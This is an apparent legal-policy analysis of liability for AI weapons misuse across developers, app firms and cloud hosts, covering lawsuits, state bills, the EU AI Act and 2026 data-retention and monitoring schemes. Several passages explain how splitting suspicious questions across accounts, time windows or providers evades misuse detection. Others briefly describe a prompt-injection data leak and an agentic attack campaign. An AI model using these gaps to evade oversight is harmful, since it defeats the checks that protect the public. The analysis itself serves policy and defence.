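On June 1, 2026, the Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The complaint alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and that it helped mass shooters, among others. Florida accuses them of deceptive business practices and creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first suit by a state against OpenAI, according to The Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

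Florida's approach largely does not depend on what OpenAI knew about any one user, because a company can deceive customers about its safeguards without knowing about a particular gunman. But the approach is only loosely related to catching misuse, since a company could comply with a law against deception by promising less and leaving its safeguards unchanged.

Uthmeier has also proposed a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The law would resemble the strict liability that others want for developers if it applied regardless of what the company knew, but it would be close to the narrow rule, with added penalties, if it required knowledge.

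In the Florida and Doe cases, as at Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product, so these cases will not settle how the layers should share the blame either. A rule based on knowledge works better when one company is involved than when three are. If the attacker had used the chemistry tutoring app, different companies would have held the name, the alarms and the stored traffic, and each could honestly have said that it did not know enough. The remedy is to make companies pass serious warnings along the chain. Once OpenAI has told the tutoring firm which code set off the alarms, the firm can look up the student and can no longer claim that it did not know.

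### The reward for not looking

The main objection to the narrow rule is that it punishes companies for finding things out. For example, two similar services might each have 20 users who are planning attacks. The first company spends $2 million a year on monitoring and stops 19 of them. Its reviewers see the twentieth account but misjudge it, and the company owes $30 million. The second company does no monitoring and stops none of its 20 users, but it owes nothing, so a rational company would copy it.

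American law on child sexual abuse material provides some evidence. Companies must report such material when they learn of it, but the statute expressly does not require them to search for it. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to the national clearinghouse and Google made about 1.5 million. Part of the gap reflects the different services they run, but Apple had also dropped a plan to scan users' photos after privacy groups opposed it. Google's figure counts against the objection, because it shows that a large company may search extensively without a legal duty. Reputation and government pressure seem to matter as well as liability.

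Under a doctrine called wilful blindness, courts already treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but this closes only a small part of the gap left by a knowledge requirement. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant can count as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This would cover a manager who told reviewers to stop opening files about a customer the company already suspected, but not a firm that never installed a monitoring system and so had no suspicion about anyone in particular.

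A duty to monitor for misuse would close more of the gap in liability, because a company with no monitoring at all would be negligent whatever it knew. Monitoring would also reduce users' privacy, and in the United States a legal duty to do it raises a constitutional problem. Courts usually treat a company's voluntary search as private, but a search that the law compels may count as the government's own, which would normally need a warrant. Prosecutors could then lose evidence against the people the duty was meant to catch. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring companies to refuse dangerous requests and cut off repeat offenders, while leaving them some choice about how to detect misuse. The duty should apply only to services that offer models with dangerous abilities, which would exclude a recipe app, for example.

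The third answer is a safe harbour, which protects companies that look for misuse. The first company would owe nothing for its reviewers' honest mistake if it had met the conditions. But companies have little reason to meet those conditions unless they risk liability otherwise. Copyright law protects internet providers that adopt a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result in *Cox* but warned that the majority's narrow test had left providers with little reason to earn that protection. An AI safe harbour would have the same problem if companies were liable only for attacks they intended to help.

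### Bills that would shield developers

Several states have considered laws that protect developers under very different conditions. Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", such as a weapon attack that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

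The Illinois bill's conditions are too weak. Publishing a report about safeguards does not show that the safeguards work, and a developer could meet the conditions without monitoring any conversations. The bill would also have removed liability for the worst attacks, which society most needs companies to guard against, while keeping it for smaller ones.

California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have required more of developers seeking protection from liability. Private bodies licensed by the state would have examined developers' safety measures, and certified developers would have had a defence against claims for injury. This is a better arrangement because someone outside the company checks its work, but developers would choose and pay their own examiners, who might compete by being lenient.

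Texas has come closest to enacting the narrow rule. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage crime or harm to others. The act does not make a company liable for someone else's misuse of its system. It also gives the company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing, which removes one reason to avoid testing. However, victims cannot sue under the act, and a company without harmful intent has little need of the defence.

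A safe harbour for weapons misuse should instead depend on how a company responds to its alarms. To qualify, a company might have to screen requests to its most dangerous models, have trained people review serious alarms within a day, tell the other companies in the chain, and report users who meet a legal threshold. A company that met these conditions would owe nothing if it misjudged a user. It would lose this protection and face an ordinary negligence claim if it chose not to monitor for misuse or ignored a specific warning, such as the one Doe says she sent.

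## The case for dividing liability among the layers

Stopping an attack may take abilities no single company has. The developer can compare requests from thousands of applications, the tutoring firm can find out who the student is, and the cloud provider can switch off rented machines. If the law makes only one of these companies liable, the others have no legal reason to use theirs.

Supporters of shared liability would give each company a duty that fits its position and divide liability according to who failed. Their case depends on the claims that several checks stop more attacks than one and that the extra checks are worth their cost. The second claim isn't always true, and legal theory offers fairly precise ways to test it.

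### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A precaution that costs $5 million and prevents $3 million of harm makes society poorer. Calabresi wanted losses to fall on the party that could prevent them most cheaply, whom lawyers now often call the least-cost avoider. If a $100 guard on a machine would prevent the same injuries as $10,000 of training for its operators, the manufacturer should pay for the injuries, because it will then fit the guard.

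Courts can rarely measure such costs. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts instead ask the easier question of who is best placed to weigh the harm against the cost of avoiding it and to act on that comparison. For weapons misuse, that is often the developer, which, unlike a small tutoring firm, can test the model for dangerous abilities.

In its simplest form, Calabresi's test picks one party to bear the whole loss. This works for the machine guard, which prevents the injuries by itself. But each AI company can stop only some attacks, so the cheapest solution may combine precautions by several companies. Making one company liable will produce that combination only if that company can use its contracts to make the others act.

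A related theory concerns gatekeepers, parties that can block a wrong by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who won't sign false accounts, for instance, can stop a fraud that needs the signature. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out the conditions under which it makes sense to hold such parties liable:

- The wrongdoing is serious, and no practical penalty would deter enough of the wrongdoers themselves.
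- The gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop it.
- They can stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.
- Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Weapons misuse is serious, and the threat of prison or damages does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. Companies have some reasons of their own to stop attacks, such as protecting their reputations, but no company would suffer anything close to the full harm of a catastrophe.

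The main difficulty is that wrongdoers have alternatives. Someone refused by one chatbot can try a competitor's, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker talked of doing, or download an open-weight model. A duty on one developer would therefore send some attackers elsewhere. Placing the same duty on every company that serves a comparably dangerous model would leave them fewer places to go. Cost is more of a problem for small application firms, which would each have to build their own checks, and for hosts that rent out bare machines and have promised not to read their customers' work.

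### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chain of one developer, one application firm and one cloud provider has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Monitoring by the developer costs $2 million a year and stops 50% of attacks. Checks by the application firm cost $1 million and stop 40%, and checks by the cloud provider cost $3 million and stop 20%. Assume for now that the checks work independently, so that the application firm stops 40% of the attacks that the developer misses.

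| Who runs checks | Cost of checks | Remaining expected loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Application firm | $1 million | $6 million | $7 million |
| Cloud provider | $3 million | $8 million | $11 million |
| Developer and application firm | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| All three | $6 million | $2.4 million | $8.4 million |

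In the cheapest arrangement, the developer and the application firm run checks and the cloud provider does not. The developer misses half of the attacks and the application firm misses 60% of those, which leaves 30% of the original loss. Having both run checks saves society $1 million a year compared with having either run them alone.

The example does not support putting the same duty on everyone. Once the developer and deployer are running their checks, the cloud provider would spend $3 million to prevent another $600,000 of expected harm. Its checks would be worth adding only if the expected loss without any checks were above $50 million, which would mean a yearly chance of attack of more than 1 in 200. The threshold falls to $15 million when a group runs an open-weight model on rented machines, because nobody else is checking. Duties on cloud providers are therefore easiest to justify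 for the most dangerous open-weight models.

The number of companies in a layer matters too. If ten application firms shared the same users and the same risk, and each had to spend $1 million on checks, together they would spend $10 million to prevent at most $4 million of harm. The developer's monitoring would cover the users of all ten. Duties on application firms therefore have to be cheap, such as attaching safety identifiers and acting on warnings, and the company that runs the model should do the expensive analysis.

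### When the checks miss the same attacks

The assumption that the checks are independent is optimistic. Suppose the application firm catches only attacks that the developer would have caught anyway. Together they still stop only 50% of attacks, so the total cost is $8 million, more than if either acted alone. If the cloud provider's checks overlap in the same way, running all three costs $11 million, more than doing nothing. At the other extreme, if the developer and the application firm never catch the same attack, together they stop 90% and the total cost falls to $4 million.

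When the developer is already monitoring, the application firm's $1 million is well spent only if its checks catch at least one in five of the attacks the developer misses. A tutoring firm that switches on the same developer's moderation filter may well catch fewer than that, because the filter and the developer's monitoring are likely to miss many of the same attacks. The firm is more likely to catch attacks the developer misses if it uses information the developer doesn't have, for example by checking who a student is or noticing that a blocked student has come back with the same bank card.

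The law should therefore require each layer to do what only it can do. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can limit prohibited content more reliably in the model than many downstream firms can with their own overlapping safeguards.

### Why damages will not pay for the application firm's checks

Now suppose the application firm has $100 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, so with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack it expects to pay at most $100,000 a year in damages. Its checks would reduce that by $40,000, or by $20,000 if the developer is also monitoring. The checks cost $1 million, so the threat of damages would make them worthwhile only if the firm had at least $2.5 billion in assets, or $5 billion if the developer were monitoring too.

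A fine for skipping the checks works better because a regulator can impose it before a catastrophe happens. If the regulator inspects a quarter of application firms each year and fines any firm it finds without checks $5 million, skipping them costs a firm $1.25 million a year on average. That is more than the checks cost, and the firm can afford it. A developer or cloud provider can achieve much the same effect by cutting off firms that skip the checks.

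### Four ways to divide the bill

Victims still need compensation if an attack gets through. Suppose the $10 billion attack happens and a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the application firm 40%.

If each company pays only its own share, the developer pays $6 billion. The application firm owes $4 billion but has only $100 million, so $3.9 billion of the victims' losses goes uncompensated. Proportionate shares seem fair between the companies, but they make the victims bear the risk that a company can't pay.

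Shares of liability can also weaken the developer's incentives if the law fixes them in advance. Suppose the developer always bore 60% of the loss, however careful it had been. With the application firm's checks in place, monitoring by the developer would cost $2 million a year and cut the expected annual loss from $6 million to $3 million. The developer would save only 60% of that reduction, or $1.8 million, so it would lose money by monitoring. If it instead had to pay in full for the attacks its monitoring would have stopped, it would face $3 million a year in liability for not monitoring, and would choose to monitor. Shares should therefore depend on which company failed in its duty.

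Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the whole $10 billion from the developer, which could recover at most $100 million from the application firm. This protects the victims as long as the developer can pay. It also gives the developer a strong reason to drop careless customers, which would help with application firms that damages can't deter. But a developer might also drop careful small firms because they work in chemistry or biology. Many American states have also restricted joint and several liability because it can make a slightly careless company pay for a very careless one that has no money.

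Compulsory insurance spreads the loss but does less for prevention than one might hope. If the application firm had to buy $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $1 million a year without checks and $600,000 with them. The $400,000 saving wouldn't pay for the checks. The sums look better for developers, whose full cover would cost $10 million a year without monitoring and $5 million with it, but it's doubtful that any insurer would promise $10 billion. The Price-Anderson Act gets around this problem for American nuclear operators by requiring each to buy private insurance and all of them to contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar pool for developers of the most capable models would give each of them a reason to care about its competitors' safeguards.

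Contract indemnities hardly matter after a $10 billion attack, because the tutoring firm could pay so little of the loss. But an indemnity could make the firm bear all of a $50 million loss, even if the developer had ignored its own alarms. The developer would then have less reason to fix the weakness before somebody exploited it on a larger scale. A statute could prevent this by making indemnities unenforceable for losses caused by the developer's own breach of duty.

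Combining these approaches looks better than relying on any one of them. Regulators would fine companies that neglect their particular duties, and courts would divide losses by fault. Joint liability or a pool would make the companies that can pay cover what the others can't.

### Two voluntary schemes

Official and industry bodies have already tried to say which layer should do what. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published guidelines that cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse among other kinds. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) concentrates on developers but gives the other companies roles as well:

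- Companies that supply computing power protect the model's files from theft.
- Model repositories adopt terms that discourage misuse, and monitor for and report evidence of it.
- Application firms start from what the developer tells them about the model, then manage the risks of their own product.
- App stores and similar platforms also monitor and report, and add safeguards to any models that people can use directly through them.

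Under the guidelines, a company that only rents out machines is expected to guard the model but not to watch how customers use it. That fits the worked example, in which the cloud provider's checks cost more than they saved.

NIST also points out that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than anything about the model does. Some steps in an attack are physical, so the least-cost avoider may sometimes be a chemical supplier that checks its customers. This is a good argument against making AI companies bear all the liability, but it is weak when applied to cyber operations, which may involve no physical materials.

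NIST (2026) still listed the document as a draft in March 2026, and the agency does not appear to have finished it since. It rested partly on President Biden's order on AI, which has since been revoked. Victims could cite it as evidence of what careful companies do, but a company could reply that it was voluntary and unfinished.

In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved a more detailed scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*. It divides an AI system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the model supplier, and under it each component should have exactly one accountable party.

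Its main example is an attack in which hidden or deceptive instructions make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such instructions and for documenting it. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate so the damage doesn't spread. The application developer should have checked what went into the chatbot and limited the data it could reach. The organisation using the chatbot should have classified its data properly and prepared a response to incidents.

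Four parties therefore answer for different failures in a single incident. CoSAI's principle of one accountable party is compatible with shared liability because it applies to each safeguard, not to the whole harm. The principle is harder to apply to agents. For safety controls on an agent's use of tools, CoSAI gives the supplier of the agent software "primary responsibility" and the application developer "supporting responsibility", and the two could easily disagree about which failures each must answer for.

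The framework is also about security, where everyone in the chain wants to keep intruders out, and it doesn't cover who pays victims. Like BSA's proposal, it has the weakness of relying on users to follow the rules and report problems. Its most useful idea for weapons misuse is a separate role for the company that runs the model, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the machines. That company must check requests as they arrive and monitor the answers.

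### The European Union's division

The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and to restrict a model's access to the market. The AI Office, which supervises models for the Commission, made its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

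The act puts its most demanding misuse duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. A Code of Practice sets out how. Following it is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to have complied with the act. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the code requires these companies to assess four risks in every case, two of which are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. A company must allow a safety margin for what it doesn't know, hold back or restrict a model if the risk is unacceptable, and keep assessing the model after release.

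Application firms have much lighter duties. A firm that builds a product on a model is the provider of an AI system, and it has to plan for foreseeable misuse only if the system counts as "high-risk". That label mostly depends on a list of sensitive uses, such as the administration of justice or access to education. The potential to help someone make a weapon isn't on the list. A chemistry tutor that only answers questions probably wouldn't be high-risk, but it would be if it also decided which pupils a school admits. The high-risk rules do not start until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

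Deployers, such as a school that gives its pupils the tutor, have even fewer duties. If the system is high-risk, they must follow its instructions and monitor how it works, but the act does not require them to look for weapons misuse. The act defines no separate role for companies that only rent out machines or for third parties that supply tools for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* treats tool suppliers as perhaps the hardest case, since an agent's tools largely determine what harm it can do.

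The act does require some cooperation between companies along the chain. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The EU rewrote this article in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) requires the original provider to give the new one technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and enough access to test the system. Suppliers of models, tools and services for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and help they will give.

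These rules offer limited protection against misuse. They concern documents and testing, and don't expressly require a developer to warn the tutoring firm that one of its students has set off alarms. The original provider can also avoid the duty to cooperate with a new provider by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many companies will presumably do so.

Supervision is divided as well. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office alone oversees a system when the same company or group made both the system and the model under it. It would therefore supervise both ChatGPT and its underlying model. For the tutoring app, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would generally supervise the tutoring firm, so neither would see the whole chain unless they shared information. The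 AI Office had only about 125 staff in late 2025. Victims cannot sue under the act itself.

The same amendments include a better model for weapons misuse, although they apply it only to sexual images made without consent and to child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it without making significant technical changes. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that comes to light. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the material. Under the Council of the EU text, a provider that keeps control of its system, for instance through a website, might also have to track and report methods of misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction under that text depends on how the provider released the system, including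 whether it is open-source.

This rule gives the provider and the deployer different duties and adjusts the provider's duties to how much control it has. It also covers systems that aren't high-risk. A weapons version would need more careful drafting, because a reviewer can usually recognise a forbidden image on sight but not a forbidden answer about chemistry. A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the rule to the most dangerous kinds of help.

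### Blaming someone else

The usual objection to shared duties is that no one ends up taking responsibility. CoSAI describes this happening after a security failure, when the model's supplier blames the customer's setup, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model. *Regulating AI Agents* calls it the many-hands problem, in which control and knowledge are so scattered that no company has a full picture of the risk. A law that only required every company in the chain to take reasonable care would probably make this worse, since each could assume that another was checking for misuse.

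Giving each company its own duty and deadline leaves it less room for excuses. Suppose a tutoring firm's app uses a model that the developer runs itself, and the law requires the developer to send serious alarms to the firm within a day and the firm to review the account within another day. A court could then tell who was at fault from the dated messages alone. If a student's code sets off alarms on Monday and the developer sends nothing, the developer is at fault. If the developer sends a warning on Tuesday and the firm leaves the account open until the attack on Friday, the firm is at fault.

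A company could still argue that its checks were unnecessary because another company was already checking. In the worked example, that defence fails for the application firm. The developer's monitoring reduces the value of the firm's checks from $4 million to $2 million, but that is still more than the $1 million they cost. The cloud provider could win with the same argument, and rightly so, because its checks would have cost more than they were worth.

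It can be harder to tell whether a bad answer came from the original model or from an application firm's changes. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg treat any answer as the joint product of the developer and the customiser. They propose that the developer test the original model in general conditions and the customiser test the altered one in its intended setting. If the developer keeps a copy of the original, investigators can put the same request to both versions. If only the altered model gives the dangerous answer, the customiser is probably to blame.

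This is a good test for fine-tuned models, though investigators would have to run each request many times, because a model can answer the same question differently. It can't settle a case in which both versions refused properly but nobody noticed that one person had asked fifty suspicious questions. Investigators need records from several companies for that. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers, found that logging across distributed infrastructure was difficult and that companies shared too little information about incidents. It also listed who should monitor as an open question. A duty to keep compatible records therefore has to come before any attempt to divide losses precisely.

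Sometimes the records will not show who failed, and victims shouldn't have to wait years while the companies argue. The law could name a company that pays first and then recovers what it can from the others, or set a fixed order of payment, as Singapore does for some phishing losses. The company that ran the model is the best candidate to pay first, since it received the requests and is usually large enough to pay. It would also have a strong reason to keep good records, because it could not recover anything from the others without them.

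## Which layer can see misuse

A company can produce records of misuse only if it kept them, and many business customers insist that it keep nothing. This matters for all five positions because each assumes that some company has the information to catch misuse. Even for the same model, which company has that information can depend on who runs the model and on the customer's privacy terms.

### Why checking single requests misses things

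Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters this example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Network administrators ask each of these questions every day. The combination is more worrying, but a filter that checks one request at a time can't detect it.

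A rough calculation shows how much the combination can add. Suppose again that one user in ten million is planning an attack, and that attackers are 1.5 times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about one in 6.7 million, which is too low to justify blocking anyone. Twenty such questions raise it to about one in 3,000, if each adds independent evidence. The user is still almost certainly innocent, but a closer look at the account would be reasonable. If the attacker spreads the 20 questions evenly over four accounts, the chance for each account is only about one in 1.3 million, so the company also has to work out that the accounts belong to the same user.

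Software can't connect a question a user asks on Monday with one they ask on Thursday unless it keeps some record of the first. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). A company could keep only a running risk score for each user, which would protect privacy better than keeping the text. But a score computed on Monday can't reflect what Thursday's question reveals about Monday's, and nobody can recheck old scores after discovering a new kind of misuse. The detection systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have built therefore work on stored text.

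AI agents make the problem larger because one task can involve many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions.

Storage has limits too. If the attacker spreads the 20 questions evenly over 90 days and the company deletes everything after 30, it has about seven of them at any time, which raise the chance to only about one in 600,000. A longer storage period would catch more attackers who spread out their questions, but the company would also store more innocent people's conversations.

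### What each company sees

The table shows what each company can normally see. Here, a company "sees" information if its software handles it, even if its staff have no right to read it.

| Company | Requests and answers | Identity | Payment | Activity across customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs its own model | Sees them, but may have promised not to keep them | The application firm, with end users as scrambled codes at most | The application firm's | Across every application it serves directly |
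| Developer whose model a cloud provider runs | Usually none | Little or nothing about end users | The cloud provider's | Totals, such as the volume of use |
| Cloud provider that runs the model | Sees them, but may have promised not to keep them | The account holder | The account holder's | Across its own customers, often for several developers' models |
| Cloud provider that only rents out machines | None, unless it opens the customer's files | The account holder | The account holder's | How much computing power each customer uses |
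| Application deployer | Everything in its own product | The end user's account | The end user's, if the product costs money | None |

Only the tutoring firm can trace a suspicious question to the chemistry student. When a group has written its own application, the company running the model is best placed to spot misuse, because it handles the text and the group is its direct customer. If that company is a cloud provider, the developer is poorly placed to catch either the student or the group.

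### The 2026 dispute over stored data

Until June 2026, approved business customers could use all of Anthropic's generally available models with zero data retention. Anthropic screened each request as it arrived and kept neither the request nor the answer.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 and withdrew that option for both. It calls models at this level of capability Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform that offers them. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. Nothing changed for ordinary consumer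 accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

The rule caused the most trouble on Amazon's Bedrock service, which customers had chosen partly because model developers never saw their data there. The new models worked only if customers turned on a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. The setting went live at the same minute as the models, without notice to customers' security teams. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that without its neutrality Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from everyone, citing a US export-control directive, though Fable 5 later returned.

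In an August risk report, Anthropic defended retention as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It admitted that customers would dislike the policy and that the company could lose business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI took a different approach. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across conversations without showing the conversations to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the customer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls. In the other, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. When OpenAI's software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer can then show OpenAI the conversation,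 for instance to appeal a suspension.

Less than two weeks later, on September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities among the things the software looks for, along with signs of stolen customer credentials. Alerts go to the customer. Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important.

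Anthropic gave way on who holds the data and who reviews it, but not on storage itself. Customers must still keep data that its systems can monitor, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out. "Zero data retention" now means that the AI company keeps nothing. Under these systems the customer still stores the conversations, and a court or a thief could get them from there.

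### Where things stood in late November

Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's Foundry is coming. Thirty-day storage remains the default for every Covered Model, including Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list on November 9.

Eligible organisations can meanwhile use the Fable models with zero data retention, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this temporary arrangement to their own internal business applications. A bank could offer Fable to its staff on these terms, but the tutoring firm could not offer it to students. Anthropic has agreed separate terms for some products that serve business customers. The limit is sensible because a bank has already checked who its employees are. Anthropic still filters individual requests and can withdraw the arrangement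 in response to misuse. The arrangement ends on Bedrock on December 31, 2026.

OpenAI had promised to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. By November 23, its terms for business developers offered Private Safety Processing with zero data retention and cited the white paper. For developers without special approval, OpenAI still keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm.

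OpenAI has also reserved the right to limit a customer's privacy protections. It can end zero data retention for a particular model and store that customer's conversations in encrypted form, which only software may review unless the law requires otherwise. It can also keep flagged conversations and have people read them when needed to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. In both cases, it must notify the customer in writing beforehand.

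### The same model on three clouds

By October 23, AWS's *Data retention* described the June data-sharing setting as obsolete. AWS now reviews the data inside its own systems and shares none of it with developers. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and scans it automatically, and its staff may read what the scans flag.

This arrangement means that Anthropic can decide how closely use of its models must be monitored and leave the monitoring to the host. Each model on Bedrock has a list of the retention settings its developer accepts, and Bedrock refuses a request if the customer's setting is too private. Legislators could do the same by attaching a monitoring duty to a dangerous model and requiring every host that offers it to comply.

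For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the requests that a classifier has flagged. In the example of the 20 questions, no single question would set off a sensible classifier, so AWS would store none of them and couldn't find the pattern. Keeping all traffic, as AWS does for Fable, avoids this problem but stores far more innocent material.

Google also runs the safeguards for the Claude models it hosts, and the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Under its terms in 2025, Google could log prompts to its own Gemini models that its classifiers flagged as suspicious, and customers could apply for an exemption.

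Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure. Under its 2025 terms, it could keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days if it suspected repeated abuse. Software reviewed them first, then employees if necessary, but OpenAI did not receive them. Approved customers could opt out through what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft then stored nothing for human review, though filters could still block individual requests.

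Claude became available on Microsoft's Foundry in November 2025 under the opposite arrangement, with Anthropic running the model on its own infrastructure and Microsoft handling access and billing. Anthropic's retention policy is consistent with this. Anthropic promises there that data from Bedrock and Google's cloud stays with Amazon and Google, but makes no such promise about Foundry. Foundry customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription.

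A student who misuses Claude through the tutoring app might therefore come to the attention of Amazon, Google or Anthropic, depending on where the tutoring firm bought access. If the student asks half of the questions through an app on Bedrock and half through one that uses Anthropic directly, Amazon and Anthropic each have only half of the evidence. The June arrangement would have let Anthropic combine the two halves, and that ability is the main thing it lost when Bedrock's customers regained their privacy.

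This weakens the case for making the developer alone liable. Such a law would hold Anthropic responsible for missing a pattern in records that AWS keeps and does not share. A statute could require hosts to send the developer the scrambled code of any user who triggers a serious alarm, without the conversation itself. But a person's code often differs between applications, so this would still miss some people.

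### Comparing the designs

Scott DePasquale, who heads a security group for large banks and other companies, said his members had asked Anthropic who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). For weapons misuse, it also matters who gets the alert and who can act on it.

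| Arrangement | Holds the conversations | Runs the detector | Receives the alert | Can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention, bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock, by default | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS, which can question or suspend the customer |
| OpenAI models on Azure, 2025 terms | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
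| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | OpenAI | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Both |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Anthropic, or AWS or Google on their own platforms | The customer | Mainly the customer; filters still block single requests |

The two newest designs, though similar, differ in what the AI company learns. OpenAI learns that a particular customer has set off, for example, a severe biological alert, and can suspend the customer on that basis. Anthropic says its alerts, called Safety Cases, go to the customer's security team, and doesn't mention receiving a copy. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own storage. According to Gogia, the dispute is over evidence, with Anthropic originally wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI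 wanting the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. By September, Anthropic had also moved the evidence to the customer, and apparently the alert too.

Neither company says it compares one customer's stored conversations with another's. If the detector checks each customer's storage separately, it can find an employee who splits a project among several accounts at one bank, but not a person who splits a project between two unrelated applications.

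### The case for privacy

If one user in ten million is an attacker, a provider has to store the conversations of about ten million people to have a chance of finding one, and it may still miss that person.

Some of those conversations carry strict legal duties. Lawyers must protect privileged material, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies handle reports about patients who became ill. Rules often limit who may see such records, so a reviewer at an AI company may not be allowed to read them. A hospital may have the contract with AWS that American health-privacy law requires, but no such contract with Anthropic. Once data went to Anthropic under the June rule, that hospital could not lawfully use Fable for patient records.

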